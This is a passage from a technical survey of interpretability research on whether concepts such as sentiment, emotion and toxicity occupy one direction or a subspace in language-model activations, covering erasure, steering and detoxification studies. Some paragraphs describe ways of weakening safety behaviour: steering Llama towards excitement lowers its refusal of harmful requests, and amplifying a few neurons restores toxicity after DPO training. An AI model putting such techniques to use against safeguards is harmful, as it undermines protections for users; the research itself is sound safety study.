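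The last column shows a better choice. The cat texts average (1.5, 0.5) and the others (0.5, 0.5), so the difference of means is (1, 0). Ablating it makes the cat texts coincide with the others and keeps happy and unhappy texts apart. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, did this with the word vectors. A single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as INLP's 35 projections, and it changed the neighbourhoods of randomly chosen words less. INLP scored better on WEAT, a test of biased word associations, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues thought it unlikely that the extra rounds remove subtler forms of bias, partly because most of the effects appeared only after linear classifiers had failed.

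*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explains why one projection can be enough. It proves that linear classifiers can learn nothing about a set of classes if, and only if, every class has the same average activation. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear classifier's average output for a class equals its output at the class's average activation, so it gives every class the same output on average. Its outputs for individual texts may still vary around that average, but under a convex loss, the kind usually used to train classifiers, this variation can't reduce the loss. No linear classifier can therefore do better than one that gives the same output for every text.

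Their method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. In the cat example, it would put both unhappy texts at (0.5, 0) and both happy ones at (1.5, 1). This would remove the cat information and keep the happy and unhappy texts (1, 1) apart.

LEACE rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction, then removes the directions in which the class averages differ. A two-valued label has two averages, which differ by a single vector, so LEACE removes at most one direction from the rescaled activations, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, and none if the averages already agree. A label with k values has k averages, which span at most k − 1 dimensions. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT, an early transformer model, LEACE removed 17 dimensions.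 INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and classifiers could still predict the part of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

So the number of dimensions an erasure test finds depends partly on whether the researcher labels the concept as binary. If the researcher sorts texts into "Western" and "non-Western", LEACE will need to remove at most one direction, however complicated the cultural differences are. If the same texts are labeled with ten countries, it may need to remove nine. With many labels the result can at least be informative, because the averages for the ten countries could lie close to a line or a plane. Noise in the estimates will almost always spread them across all nine dimensions, so a researcher has to compare how much the averages vary along each dimension with what noise alone would produce.

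A failed linear probe does not mean that the information is gone. After 35 rounds of INLP, a small non-linear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. LEACE's guarantee also does not cover every measure of a linear probe's performance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* gives the example of AUROC, which measures how often a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If the negative cases all score 0 and, of every four positive cases, three score 1 and one scores −3, both groups average 0, but a positive case outranks a negative one 75% of the time. Similarly, a linear probe could still partly detect the exclusive-or pattern of greetings.

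Information can also survive inside subgroups. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender may be unreadable across a whole dataset but readable among the nurses in it. This may help explain a result that Belrose and colleagues report for short biographies. They erased gender by removing the one direction that a binary label allows, after which a linear classifier could only guess at gender. The gap between women and men in how often an existing classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the profession classifier on the erased activations, the gap rose to 0.158, so most of the bias remained.

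The choice of eraser also affects conclusions about what a model uses. In the part-of-speech experiment, LEACE damaged BERT's word predictions most at layer 11, while INLP damaged them most at layer 6. INLP removed so many dimensions that Belrose and colleagues thought it difficult to attribute the damage to parts of speech. When they used LEACE to erase parts of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B, the information needed to predict the text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. As a control, they erased random subspaces of the same size, which left it at 0.69. Erasing parts of speech with a cruder method raised it to 3.24, which would have exaggerated how much the model depends on them.

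### Steering with one vector

Engineers care most about whether a single vector changes the behaviour, but that result does not establish how many dimensions the concept has. A vector can work even when the concept is not one-dimensional, or fail even when it is.

Xu's judge models are a counterexample to the first. Their biases varied over three to five dimensions, but one vector for each bias was enough to control the grades in both directions. Adding the most effective vector to clean inputs shifted the distribution of grades by between 0.85 and 3.43 points, depending on the type of bias, while random vectors of the same length shifted it by 0.14 to 0.31 on average. When Xu and colleagues subtracted a bias vector from biased inputs they had not used to compute it, they removed about half of the distortion.

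A vector can steer a behaviour without capturing all of it or aligning exactly with its direction. If the behaviour depends on the position along u, a vector with a cosine of 0.5 to u has the full effect at twice the strength. The rest of the vector moves the activation perpendicular to u, which may cause side effects but doesn't cancel the movement along u. On the triangle of regions, for example, one vector was enough to reach region B.

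To count dimensions by steering, a researcher compares one vector with two, three or more and finds the point where adding directions stops improving control. Wang and colleagues call the number of directions at that point the steering dimensionality of a behaviour. Few steering studies make this comparison, and the answer can change as the evidence grows. Researchers first tied refusal to a single direction, for example, and later to several.

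Failure is even harder to interpret, and by 2024 it was clear that steering often fails. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of steering varied considerably between inputs, and that for several concepts, vectors generalised badly when the prompt was changed in reasonable ways. For some concepts, spurious biases accounted for a good part of the effect. For example, a vector might work partly by making the model prefer the letter A, which researchers can check by re-labelling the answer options.

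Averages can hide this kind of unreliability. If a vector raises the score of the desired answer by 3 on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other 40%, the average gain is still 1.4.

Braun looked for the causes of unreliable steering in the training data. He measured two properties of the activations behind each vector for 36 behaviours that earlier work had found to differ widely in how well they could be steered. One was agreement, the cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector, which is the square root of the projection share along that vector. The other was separability, which is how far apart the activations with and without the behaviour lie along the line between their averages, relative to their spread. Behaviours with higher agreement and better separability could be steered more reliably. Braun took this as support for his view that the unreliable behaviours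 are non-linear in the model.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* extends these measurements to six models from three families and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. For each dataset, the researchers plotted the model's preference for the desired answer against the steering strength and used the slope to measure steerability. The best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the average difference divided by the total variance within the two groups. Its correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the models, and Braun's agreement measure was nearly as good a predictor.

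The number of dimensions hardly mattered by comparison. The researchers estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activation differences, roughly the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the cloud they form. Its correlation with steerability was only 0.16 to 0.39, and the correlation across all models fell to 0.07 after they controlled for the layer. If single vectors failed mainly because concepts have too many dimensions, one would expect a clear negative correlation. However, the measure is imperfect because intrinsic dimension can be lower than the number of dimensions the points span. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one, since an angle is enough to locate a point on it, but it spans a plane. The estimate also includes variation unrelated to the concept.

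To find out why the signal-to-noise ratio predicts success, the researchers generated artificial activations from one known direction plus a varying number of other features. The ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the average difference matched the true direction. So when steering fails, a good direction may still exist that the contrastive pairs didn't recover. But the artificial data always contained one true direction, so the experiment could not test how the ratio behaves when a concept has two directions or when its direction changes with context.

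This leaves at least two explanations for the behaviours that Braun could not steer reliably. Random noise probably doesn't fully explain the failures, because by the averaging formula 250 independent pairs would recover even a weak shared direction. But his pairs may not have been independent. If a dataset's questions repeatedly cover the same few topics, it contains far fewer than 250 separate pieces of evidence. Engineers can use agreement and separability to tell that a vector is likely to steer poorly, but not to identify the reason.

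Some failures have more ordinary causes, such as the wrong layer or strength. For Xu's judge models, the best strength ranged from about 2 at layer 7 to about 76 at layer 31, with every vector scaled to length one. Someone who tried a strength of 2 at layer 31 might well have concluded that the bias had no direction.

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared single directions with a range of other ways of controlling a model. They used two sizes of Gemma-2, with 500 concepts for each of the four layers they examined. Another language model rated every steered reply from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a reply that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction scores zero.

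Asking for the concept in the prompt beat every steering method, and finetuning came next. The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept, but it steered worse than a prompt. Of the methods based on activations, only a new one that Wu and colleagues trained for both detection and steering came close to prompting and finetuning.

The activation methods all steered with one direction per concept, so these results don't show how many dimensions the 500 concepts have, or whether adding a second direction would have raised the scores to the level of prompting. A prompt changes activations at many tokens and layers, in ways that depend on the rest of the text, and developers trained the model to follow instructions. Any of these could explain why prompting scored higher. A vector could also score lower on fluency or relevance even if it captured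 the concept perfectly.

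## Sentiment: a strong shared direction and what it leaves out

Sentiment seems the concept most likely to be a single direction. Radford and colleagues found it in one unit of a network in 2017, and steering researchers have used it as a benchmark ever since. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) made the most thorough case for a single sentiment direction in transformers. The paper studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small models with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and concluded that one direction, running from negative to positive, captures most of sentiment.

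### Five estimates of one direction

Tigges and colleagues generated short reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it", each followed by "Conclusion: This movie is". The model had to complete the sentence with a word like "great" or "terrible". They recorded the activation at the adjective and estimated a sentiment direction in five ways.

Three of the methods were the difference of means, a linear probe and the first principal component. K-means clustering sorts the activations into two groups without using labels, and the direction runs from one group's centre to the other's. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a direction until swapping the positions of a positive and a negative review along it changes the model's next word as much as possible.

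In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosines between these five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, while none had a cosine above 0.03 with a random direction. Tigges and colleagues call them noisy approximations of the same direction. This fits the probe and the difference of means, which are within 8 degrees of each other, but it overstates the similarity between K-means and DAS, which are 43 degrees apart.

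The directions also worked on text unlike the template. K-means was fitted on only 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives, yet the same method in a larger Pythia model gave plausible sentiment readings for the opening of *Harry Potter* in French. The direction also reflected context, not just whether a word is usually pleasant. In 27 examples of negation, such as "Don't doubt it", the researchers compared the negated word's position along the direction in layers 1 and 10 of GPT-2 small. Between those layers, the word moved from one side, positive or negative, to the other in 78–100% of cases, depending on the method.

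### Swapping one coordinate

To find out whether the model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues took two texts of opposite sentiment and swapped only their positions along it. If h is the activation for one text and g the activation for the other, the new activation is

h' = h − (h·u)u + (g·u)u

This swap changes only the activation's position along u, replacing it with the position the model produced for another text. Steering, by contrast, can push an activation further along u than any real text would.

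They tried the swap in Pythia-1.4B on template reviews with new adjectives and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews with human labels. They dropped the 17% of phrases from the real reviews that the model misclassified before the swap, and made 460 pairs from the rest.

| Method | Extreme words classified correctly, GPT-2 small | Template reviews flipped, Pythia-1.4B | Real reviews flipped, Pythia-1.4B |
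|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 86% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Difference of means | 80% | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | 89% | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 78% | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| First principal component | 81% | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | – | 0% | 0.6% |

The word test took tokens from web text at the far ends of each direction and checked them against labels from GPT-4. All five methods did reasonably well on this test and on the template reviews. On real reviews from the Treebank, DAS flipped about three times as many verdicts as any other method. The researchers warn that DAS can overfit, but it was trained only on the template, so overfitting can't easily explain its lead on the Treebank. The difference of means, which engineers normally use for steering, flipped about one verdict in six. The usual method can therefore miss a good sentiment direction even when one exists.

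Tigges and colleagues also let DAS learn a two- or three-dimensional subspace, which is close to the test of steering dimensionality described in the last section. The extra dimensions lowered the share of real reviews flipped, to 49.0% with two dimensions and 39.4% with three. This supports a one-dimensional account, though the training data limited what DAS could learn from extra dimensions. Every template review was simply good or bad, so beyond polarity DAS had little to find except quirks of the template.

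In a steering test on GPT-2 small, the researchers started with a glowing review and added increasingly large negative multiples of the sentiment direction to the model's activations. The continuations became steadily more negative and remained fairly coherent.

### Verdicts stored at commas and names

The best-known result comes from Tigges and colleagues, who ablated the DAS direction from every token at every layer of Pythia-2.8B and asked the model to classify Treebank reviews. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%. The published version of the paper, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), reports the same fall.

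The experiment used only reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly, the second of which made the starting accuracy 100%. The 76% applies to reviews the model could already classify, and the effect on harder reviews could differ.

They needed the commas because the model does not store sentiment only on emotional words. In the template reviews, some attention heads in GPT-2 small copied sentiment from the adjective and verb to the last "movie" token, and later heads read it from there. In stories where one character loves parties and another hates them, Pythia-2.8B similarly gathered each character's attitude at the comma after the relevant phrase, then at the character's name when the name reappeared near the end. Tigges and colleagues call this summarisation.

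The summaries mattered about as much as the words. In the party stories, swapping the information at the commas reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 37%, and swapping the phrases before them reduced it by 38%. The model relied more on punctuation when more text followed the phrases. With 22 irrelevant tokens after each phrase, the full stops had 15% more effect than the phrases.

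In the film reviews, removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%. Replacing each comma's entire activation with the average for commas instead lowered it to 81%. This replacement removed everything specific to each comma but lowered accuracy barely more than removing one direction, so nearly all that the commas contributed to this task seems to lie along that direction. This may be the paper's best evidence for a one-dimensional representation.

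The sentiment direction captures less of the relevant information at adjectives and verbs than at commas. In GPT-2 small, swapping the adjective and verb information along the sentiment direction flipped 58.3% of the template reviews, while swapping it along all directions flipped 97%. One possible explanation is that an adjective's activation holds many facts about the word, several of which help to predict the conclusion, whereas a comma's activation holds little besides the sentiment.

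Later probing of larger models fits this account. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) reports that polarity is easiest to read in the middle layers of LLaMA models, and that the last token is not always the best place to read it. Tigges and colleagues had also found that their directions transferred best to real reviews in the middle layers.

They were not certain that they had found a universal sentiment direction. They suggested that it might be only "the first principal component" of directions used in different sentiment tasks, and suspected that it could split into more specific features. Even in these small models, they also found a separate direction for emotionally charged words of either polarity. Adding the polarity direction to it gives a direction for positive words, and subtracting the polarity direction gives one for negative words.

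### Tone, audience and the rest of the difference

Du and colleagues studied what a shared direction leaves out. They had GPT-4o invent neutral events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation, and give each a good and a bad outcome. GPT-4o then wrote each version once in each of four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and once for each of four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers). After filtering, 221 events remained, giving 221 × 8 × 2 = 3,536 texts. These form pairs that share an event and a tone or audience but differ in outcome.

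The researchers ran the texts through Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They estimated a sentiment direction from 155 events and tested it on 33 others. Averaged differences aligned closely with this direction (median cosines of 0.953–0.975), but single pairs had median projection shares of only 0.172–0.301.

The remainder also contained some information about tone and audience. Du and colleagues removed the shared direction, averaged the remainders for each tone, and assigned the remainders from new events to the nearest average. The accuracy of these assignments beat the 95th percentile of results with shuffled labels by 11 to 36 percentage points. For audiences, the margin was 5 to 33 points.

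The tone and audience averages also formed compact subspaces. Four averages span at most three dimensions, and if they were equally far apart, each dimension would account for a third of their variance. In these models, one direction accounted for 67–82% of the variance and two for 90–95%. These figures describe averages over many events, so the remainder of any single pair could still need many more dimensions. Erasing the tone or audience subspace cut the measures of tone and audience to 46–64% of their original values, while erasing random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect.

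Du and colleagues conclude that a single direction doesn't capture sentiment representations, but the remainder contains wording as well as sentiment. In the restaurant event, the change was "inadequately communicated" in the formal version, "a confusing message" in the casual version, and something the restaurant "didn't tell everyone well" in the version for children. Each style uses different words for a bad outcome, so wording alone could make the remainder differ by tone.

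A model with two numbers per token can give results that resemble Du's even though its sentiment is one-dimensional by construction. Let the first number be polarity and the second be word length. Suppose formal texts use longer words for good outcomes than for bad ones, while casual texts do the reverse. The difference between the positive and negative text might then be (1, 2) for a formal pair and (1, −2) for a casual pair. The average is (1, 0), so the shared direction is exactly polarity, and its projection share in each pair is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The tone can be read perfectly from the remainders, 2 and −2.

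The steering experiment is also inconclusive. Du and colleagues prompted Llama to write in one tone and added a vector for another. GPT-4o, as a blind judge, compared the results with unsteered text and with text steered by a random vector or towards a wrong or opposite tone. It chose the text steered towards the target tone in 92.8% of 608 comparisons, and Claude Sonnet 5, judging the same texts, chose it in 93.6%. The steered text kept the requested polarity in 98.7% of cases.

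These are strong results for controlling tone, but the researchers built the tone vectors by averaging positive and negative texts together for each tone, rather than taking the difference between them. They then subtracted the average for all four tones and removed any component along the sentiment direction. A tone shift that is the same for both polarities cancels out of the positive–negative difference, and one that is opposite for the two polarities cancels out of the tone vector. The experiment shows that Llama's tone can change while its polarity stays the same, but not that the remainder of the sentiment difference is part of sentiment.

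To show that, a researcher could remove the shared direction and test whether the remainder still affects the model's judgement of good and bad. The ablation in Pythia came close to this test, and 12 of the 50 points above chance remained. Some of those 12 points may come from an imperfect estimate of the direction. Even so, they are a better measure of what one direction misses about polarity than the 70–83% of squared length that lies outside Du's direction.

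### Valence and arousal

Two of Du's tones, enthusiastic and restrained, can express the same opinion with different intensity. Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and their arousal, which runs from calm to excited. Sentiment benchmarks mostly measure valence, usually with only two labels.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, looked for valence (pleasantness) and arousal in Llama 3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. They used texts labelled with 27 emotions and subtracted the average activation for neutral text from the average for each emotion. In Llama, the first principal component of the 27 resulting vectors correlated at up to 0.89 with the model's own ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. No single component correlated above 0.54 with arousal. Combining several components raised the correlations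 to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal.

A regression on several components can fit only 27 emotions well partly by chance, so new material gives a better test. Sun and colleagues compared the positions of 44,728 English words along the two axes with human ratings. The correlation was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. The researchers attribute the gap partly to the lack of context, since the same word can appear in a calm sentence or an agitated one. The evidence is still much stronger for a valence direction than for an arousal direction.

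Steering only partly separated the two. Sun and colleagues steered Llama in both directions along each axis on neutral prompts and used trained classifiers to score the output from 1 to 5.

| Push | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Towards pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| Towards unpleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| Towards excited | negligible | +0.50 |
| Towards calm | negligible | −0.16 |

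Steering in either direction along the valence axis raised arousal. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a property of language: people rate very pleasant and very unpleasant words as more exciting than neutral ones. If the valence vector had merely contained some of the arousal direction, reversing it would have lowered arousal.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found a layout that fits this explanation. For each pair of emotions, they trained a classifier on a model's activations to distinguish the two, and used its accuracy as the distance between them. On the resulting maps for Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-70B, the emotions formed a V, with neutral at the point, positive emotions along one arm and negative emotions along the other. Intensity increases outward along each arm. The layout that Sun and colleagues describe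 as a circle is only loosely circular, since distances from the centre vary by roughly a quarter to a third of their average.

Choi and Weber's maps are two-dimensional, but the underlying distances were spread over many more dimensions. For 20 emotions in Gemma, their measure of the effective number of dimensions was about 17, close to the maximum of 19. The way they defined distance probably explains much of this. The classifiers were over 90% accurate on average in every layer, so most pairs of emotions came out almost equally far apart, and 20 equidistant points need 19 dimensions. Gemma still had a significantly dominant first axis, which Choi and Weber link to valence, in 16 of its 42 layers. They found modest curvature overall and judged linear methods a good approximation.

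Other studies have also found that emotions have a shared structure. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) describes a low-dimensional emotional space that carries over to eight datasets in five languages. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) identifies representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Choi and Weber, these representations are also organised by valence and arousal.

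Steering towards positive sentiment can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and Sun and colleagues offer an explanation. Llama usually begins a refusal with "I can't", and typical refusal words lie towards the unpleasant, calm side of the plane. Words that begin a helpful answer, such as "Here", lie towards the pleasant side. Arousal, the second dimension, had a more consistent effect, which someone looking only at the sentiment direction would miss. A moderate push towards excitement lowered the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 86.5% to 59.5%.

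In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) studied a method that scores a text's sentiment by its position along a single vector. The method captured patterns that generalised, but they describe its assumption that sentiment is linear as approximate.

A single direction therefore approximates polarity well, meaning whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, so they lie on the same side of the valence axis and differ mainly in arousal. An engineer can use one vector to turn praise into complaint, but needs at least one more to choose between an angry complaint and a sad one.

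## Toxicity: one probe direction or a subspace

Toxicity benchmarks, like sentiment benchmarks, usually have two labels. A single linear probe on a language model's activations can predict whether a comment is toxic, and subtracting the probe's vector makes the model's text less abusive. But the weights that produce toxic words point in several directions, some promoting swearing and others contempt or sexual language. Some researchers have concluded that detoxifying a model requires removing a subspace rather than a single direction.

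### A probe and 128 value vectors

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, traced toxicity to individual weights in GPT-2 Medium, a small model with 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per token. They took 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, averaged the last layer's activations over each comment, and trained a linear probe on these averages. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. How good this is depends on the mix of comments, because if 90% were non-toxic, a classifier that labelled every comment non-toxic would be correct 90% of the time.

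The researchers then looked for weights that push activations towards the probe's vector. Each neuron i in a feed-forward network has a key vector kᵢ, which determines how active the neuron is, and a value vector vᵢ, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to that activity:

FFN(h) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = σ(h·kᵢ)

The function σ passes large positive inputs through almost unchanged and turns negative inputs into small negative numbers. The value vectors are the same for every text, so we can find which words a neuron promotes by taking the dot product of its value vector with each word's stored vector. GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 value vectors, and Lee and colleagues kept the 128 with the highest cosine similarity to the probe.

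These 128 vectors promoted different kinds of words. One promoted swear words and "garbage", another "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and another sexual terms. The researchers summarised the vectors by stacking them into a matrix and applying singular value decomposition (SVD). The leading direction promoted swear words and insults, the second promoted words for sexual acts, and the third promoted words for women's bodies, along with "girlfriend".

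SVD would find several directions in almost any set of 128 vectors. The difference in vocabulary is better evidence that toxicity has several dimensions, since a text can be contemptuous without being obscene.

To test the vectors, Lee and colleagues subtracted them one at a time from the last layer while the model continued 1,199 prompts known to elicit extremely toxic text. An automated classifier scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next word. They set the strength of each subtraction to keep perplexity close to that of a version of the model trained to avoid toxicity.

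| Change to GPT-2 Medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Probe vector subtracted | 0.245 | 23.56 |
| Leading SVD direction subtracted | 0.268 | 23.48 |
| One value vector subtracted | 0.305 | 23.30 |
| Training against toxicity | 0.208 | 23.34 |

Subtracting the probe vector alone achieved 85% of the toxicity reduction that training did. Subtracting the three SVD directions together might have matched training, but Lee and colleagues reported results only for single vectors.

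### What training left in place

Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of continuations for the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They built 24,576 pairs from Wikipedia sentences. The preferred continuation in each pair was GPT-2's own, and they generated the other, toxic continuation by using the probe to push the model towards abuse.

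Training barely changed the weights. Every parameter vector, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. But the neurons that add the toxic value vectors became less active, because small changes to many value vectors in earlier layers together shifted the activations away from those neurons' key vectors.

Most of the altered neurons had slightly negative activations on these prompts, so changing a value vector in one direction moved the residual stream in the opposite direction. When Lee and colleagues plotted activations at layer 19, the trained model's points were consistently displaced from the original model's along the average difference between the two. The change was therefore spread over many neurons but, at least in that layer, lay largely along one direction.

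The toxic behaviour was also easy to restore. Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors for the seven value vectors closest to the probe by ten, which made those neurons respond more strongly. Toxicity rose back to 0.458, with no increase in perplexity.

### Many neurons, one probe

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that toxic neurons account for only a small part of DPO's effect on toxicity. In each of four models, they set the activations of the 256 neurons most aligned with a toxicity probe to their post-DPO averages and left the rest of the original model unchanged. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The result is compatible with Lee's seven neurons, because amplifying a few neurons can cause toxic text even when suppressing them isn't enough to prevent it.

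Yang and colleagues then measured how training changed each neuron's contribution along the probe. Between 52% and 58% of neurons pushed less towards toxicity than before, and the others pushed more. The fall in toxicity was the net result of many small changes.

They used this finding to design an edit that needs no training. It selects the 55% of neurons most aligned with the probe and changes each one's activation by 1%, in whichever direction lowers its contribution to toxicity. The table compares this edit with DPO and with subtracting the probe vector from the last layer. The numbers in brackets are log perplexity.

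| Model | Unmodified | Probe subtracted | DPO | Many small edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 (3.08) | 0.310 (3.19) | 0.210 (3.15) | 0.203 (3.08) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 (1.94) | 0.335 (2.72) | 0.241 (2.69) | 0.241 (1.96) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 (4.61) | 0.260 (5.52) | 0.245 (5.15) | 0.216 (4.56) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 (1.76) | 0.350 (2.23) | 0.191 (2.01) | 0.125 (1.77) |

Subtracting one vector lowered toxicity by 31–47%, between half and nearly all of the reduction DPO achieved. But it sharply raised perplexity in the larger models. In Llama, log perplexity rose by 0.78, so perplexity more than doubled.

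The small edits did at least as well as DPO with almost no change in perplexity, although the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped 5–13% less with the real text. These edits got all their information about toxicity from the same probe that performed worse as a steering vector. Plain subtraction may therefore do worse because of how it uses the direction, rather than because dimensions are missing.

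However, the edits don't prove that one fixed vector is enough. Each neuron's change lies along its own value vector and grows with the neuron's activation, so the total change differs from text to text and includes directions other than the probe's.

Yang and colleagues also tried to replace the probe with a subspace in GPT-2 Medium. They applied SVD to 128 toxic value vectors, kept three directions, and measured how DPO changed each neuron's contribution along each direction. 74.3% of neurons moved towards less toxicity along at least one direction and towards more along another. They concluded that they could not sort neurons into coherent groups this way and went back to the single probe.

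The 74.3% is almost exactly what chance would produce, so it is not strong evidence that toxicity is multi-dimensional. If every neuron moved up or down at random on each of three directions, all three signs would agree in 2 of 8 cases, so 75% of neurons would show a conflict. The same applies to the paper's finding that 74.7% of value vectors point towards one SVD direction and away from another.

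The three directions also varied between studies. Yang's second direction promoted mild insults such as "stupid", while Lee's promoted sexual words, although both teams used 128 value vectors from the same model. When several directions are about equally strong, SVD can return different axes for nearly the same subspace. Whether a neuron's signs conflict then depends on which axes SVD returns.

### Removing five to fourteen directions

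In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) make the most direct case for a subspace. They showed in GPT-2 Medium and Qwen3-0.6B that a value vector's effect depends on the sign and size of the neuron's activation. Some vectors that seem harmless promote swear words when the activation is negative. Multiplying the positive activations of toxic neurons by ten quickly raised toxicity. In Qwen3, setting the signs of the activations so that every neuron pushed away from the probe's direction brought toxicity close to zero.

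Silencing the 500 most toxic value vectors, by contrast, lowered the toxicity score by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in Qwen3. Duan and colleagues infer that the remaining vectors can combine to recreate toxic content, so a method must remove the entire toxic subspace.

These experiments are good evidence that toxicity doesn't come from only a few neurons, but they would give the same results if toxicity were a single direction. If that direction were (1, 0), a neuron with the value vector (−1, 0) would look non-toxic, but with an activation of −0.5 it would add (0.5, 0) and increase toxicity. Thousands of neurons could contribute in this way, and silencing 500 other neurons would leave most of them working. Ablating that direction would remove every neuron's contribution to toxicity.

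Another of their tests is weaker evidence than it seems for their conclusion that toxic directions are shared across layers. They took a toxic direction from a middle layer, added 100 times that direction to average activations in early and late layers, and found that the words closest to the result became swear words. But they used the same word vectors to interpret every layer, so adding a large enough multiple of a direction that promotes swear words would give this result in any layer.

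Comparing layers is more informative. Toxic directions from some neighbouring layers were nearly identical, but other directions that also promoted toxic words had much lower cosine similarities with each other. This suggests that there is more than one toxic direction.

Duan's method, GLOSS, builds a subspace in several steps:

1. Run 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model and take the difference between the feed-forward outputs at each layer.
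2. Centre these differences and use SVD to find candidate directions.
3. Score each candidate by how many of its top words appear on a list of bad words, and keep the high scorers.
4. Take enough principal components of these to explain 75–80% of their variance.
5. Remove the resulting subspace from the feed-forward output weights in a range of layers.

The number of dimensions depends partly on the 75–80% threshold, as it did for the judge models. Centring can also discard the shift that all toxic texts share.

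The researchers tested GLOSS on six models. The toxicity scores in the table come from the same kind of prompts that Lee used. Fluency measures the variety of two- and three-word sequences, so it falls when a model repeats itself.

| Model | Dimensions removed | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12 of 2,560 | 0.471 → 0.262 | 11.85 → 14.03 | 5.22 → 4.89 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 of 4,096 | 0.452 → 0.253 | 10.60 → 11.38 | 5.41 → 5.35 |
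| Qwen3-14B | 14 of 5,120 | 0.469 → 0.214 | 9.67 → 10.14 | 5.59 → 5.42 |
| GPT-J-6B | 5 of 4,096 | 0.453 → 0.283 | 13.24 → 14.27 | 5.10 → 4.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 4,096 | 0.427 → 0.245 | 9.71 → 11.16 | 5.44 → 5.17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8 of 3,584 | 0.424 → 0.228 | 15.76 → 17.37 | 5.40 → 4.94 |

Removing the subspace GLOSS finds lowered toxicity by 38–54%, while removing random subspaces of the same size changed it by at most 0.014, so the directions GLOSS finds matter. This control can't show how many of them matter, because the first direction alone might account for most of the effect. Duan and colleagues give no results for a single direction. On Qwen3-14B, they found that keeping more components in the subspace lowered toxicity further and raised perplexity, but a stronger edit along one direction could have the same two effects.

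The results on Llama-3.1-8B can be roughly compared with those for Yang's single vector. Removing seven directions with GLOSS lowered toxicity by 43% and raised perplexity by 15%, while subtracting the probe vector lowered toxicity by 32% and more than doubled perplexity. The subspace looks much better, but the two interventions differ in more than the number of dimensions. Yang and colleagues steered every token at the last layer, even in harmless text, while GLOSS erases directions from the weights of many layers, which has little effect on text that doesn't involve those directions. The unmodified model's toxicity scores also differ, at 0.496 and 0.427, so the two teams evidently measured toxicity differently.

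### A subspace of 1,024 dimensions

In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed a far larger subspace, and only from the last layer's activations. They had each model continue 2,000 prompts and scored every continuation for toxicity, then masked one token at a time and scored the text again. They counted a token as toxic if masking it lowered the score by at least 0.5.

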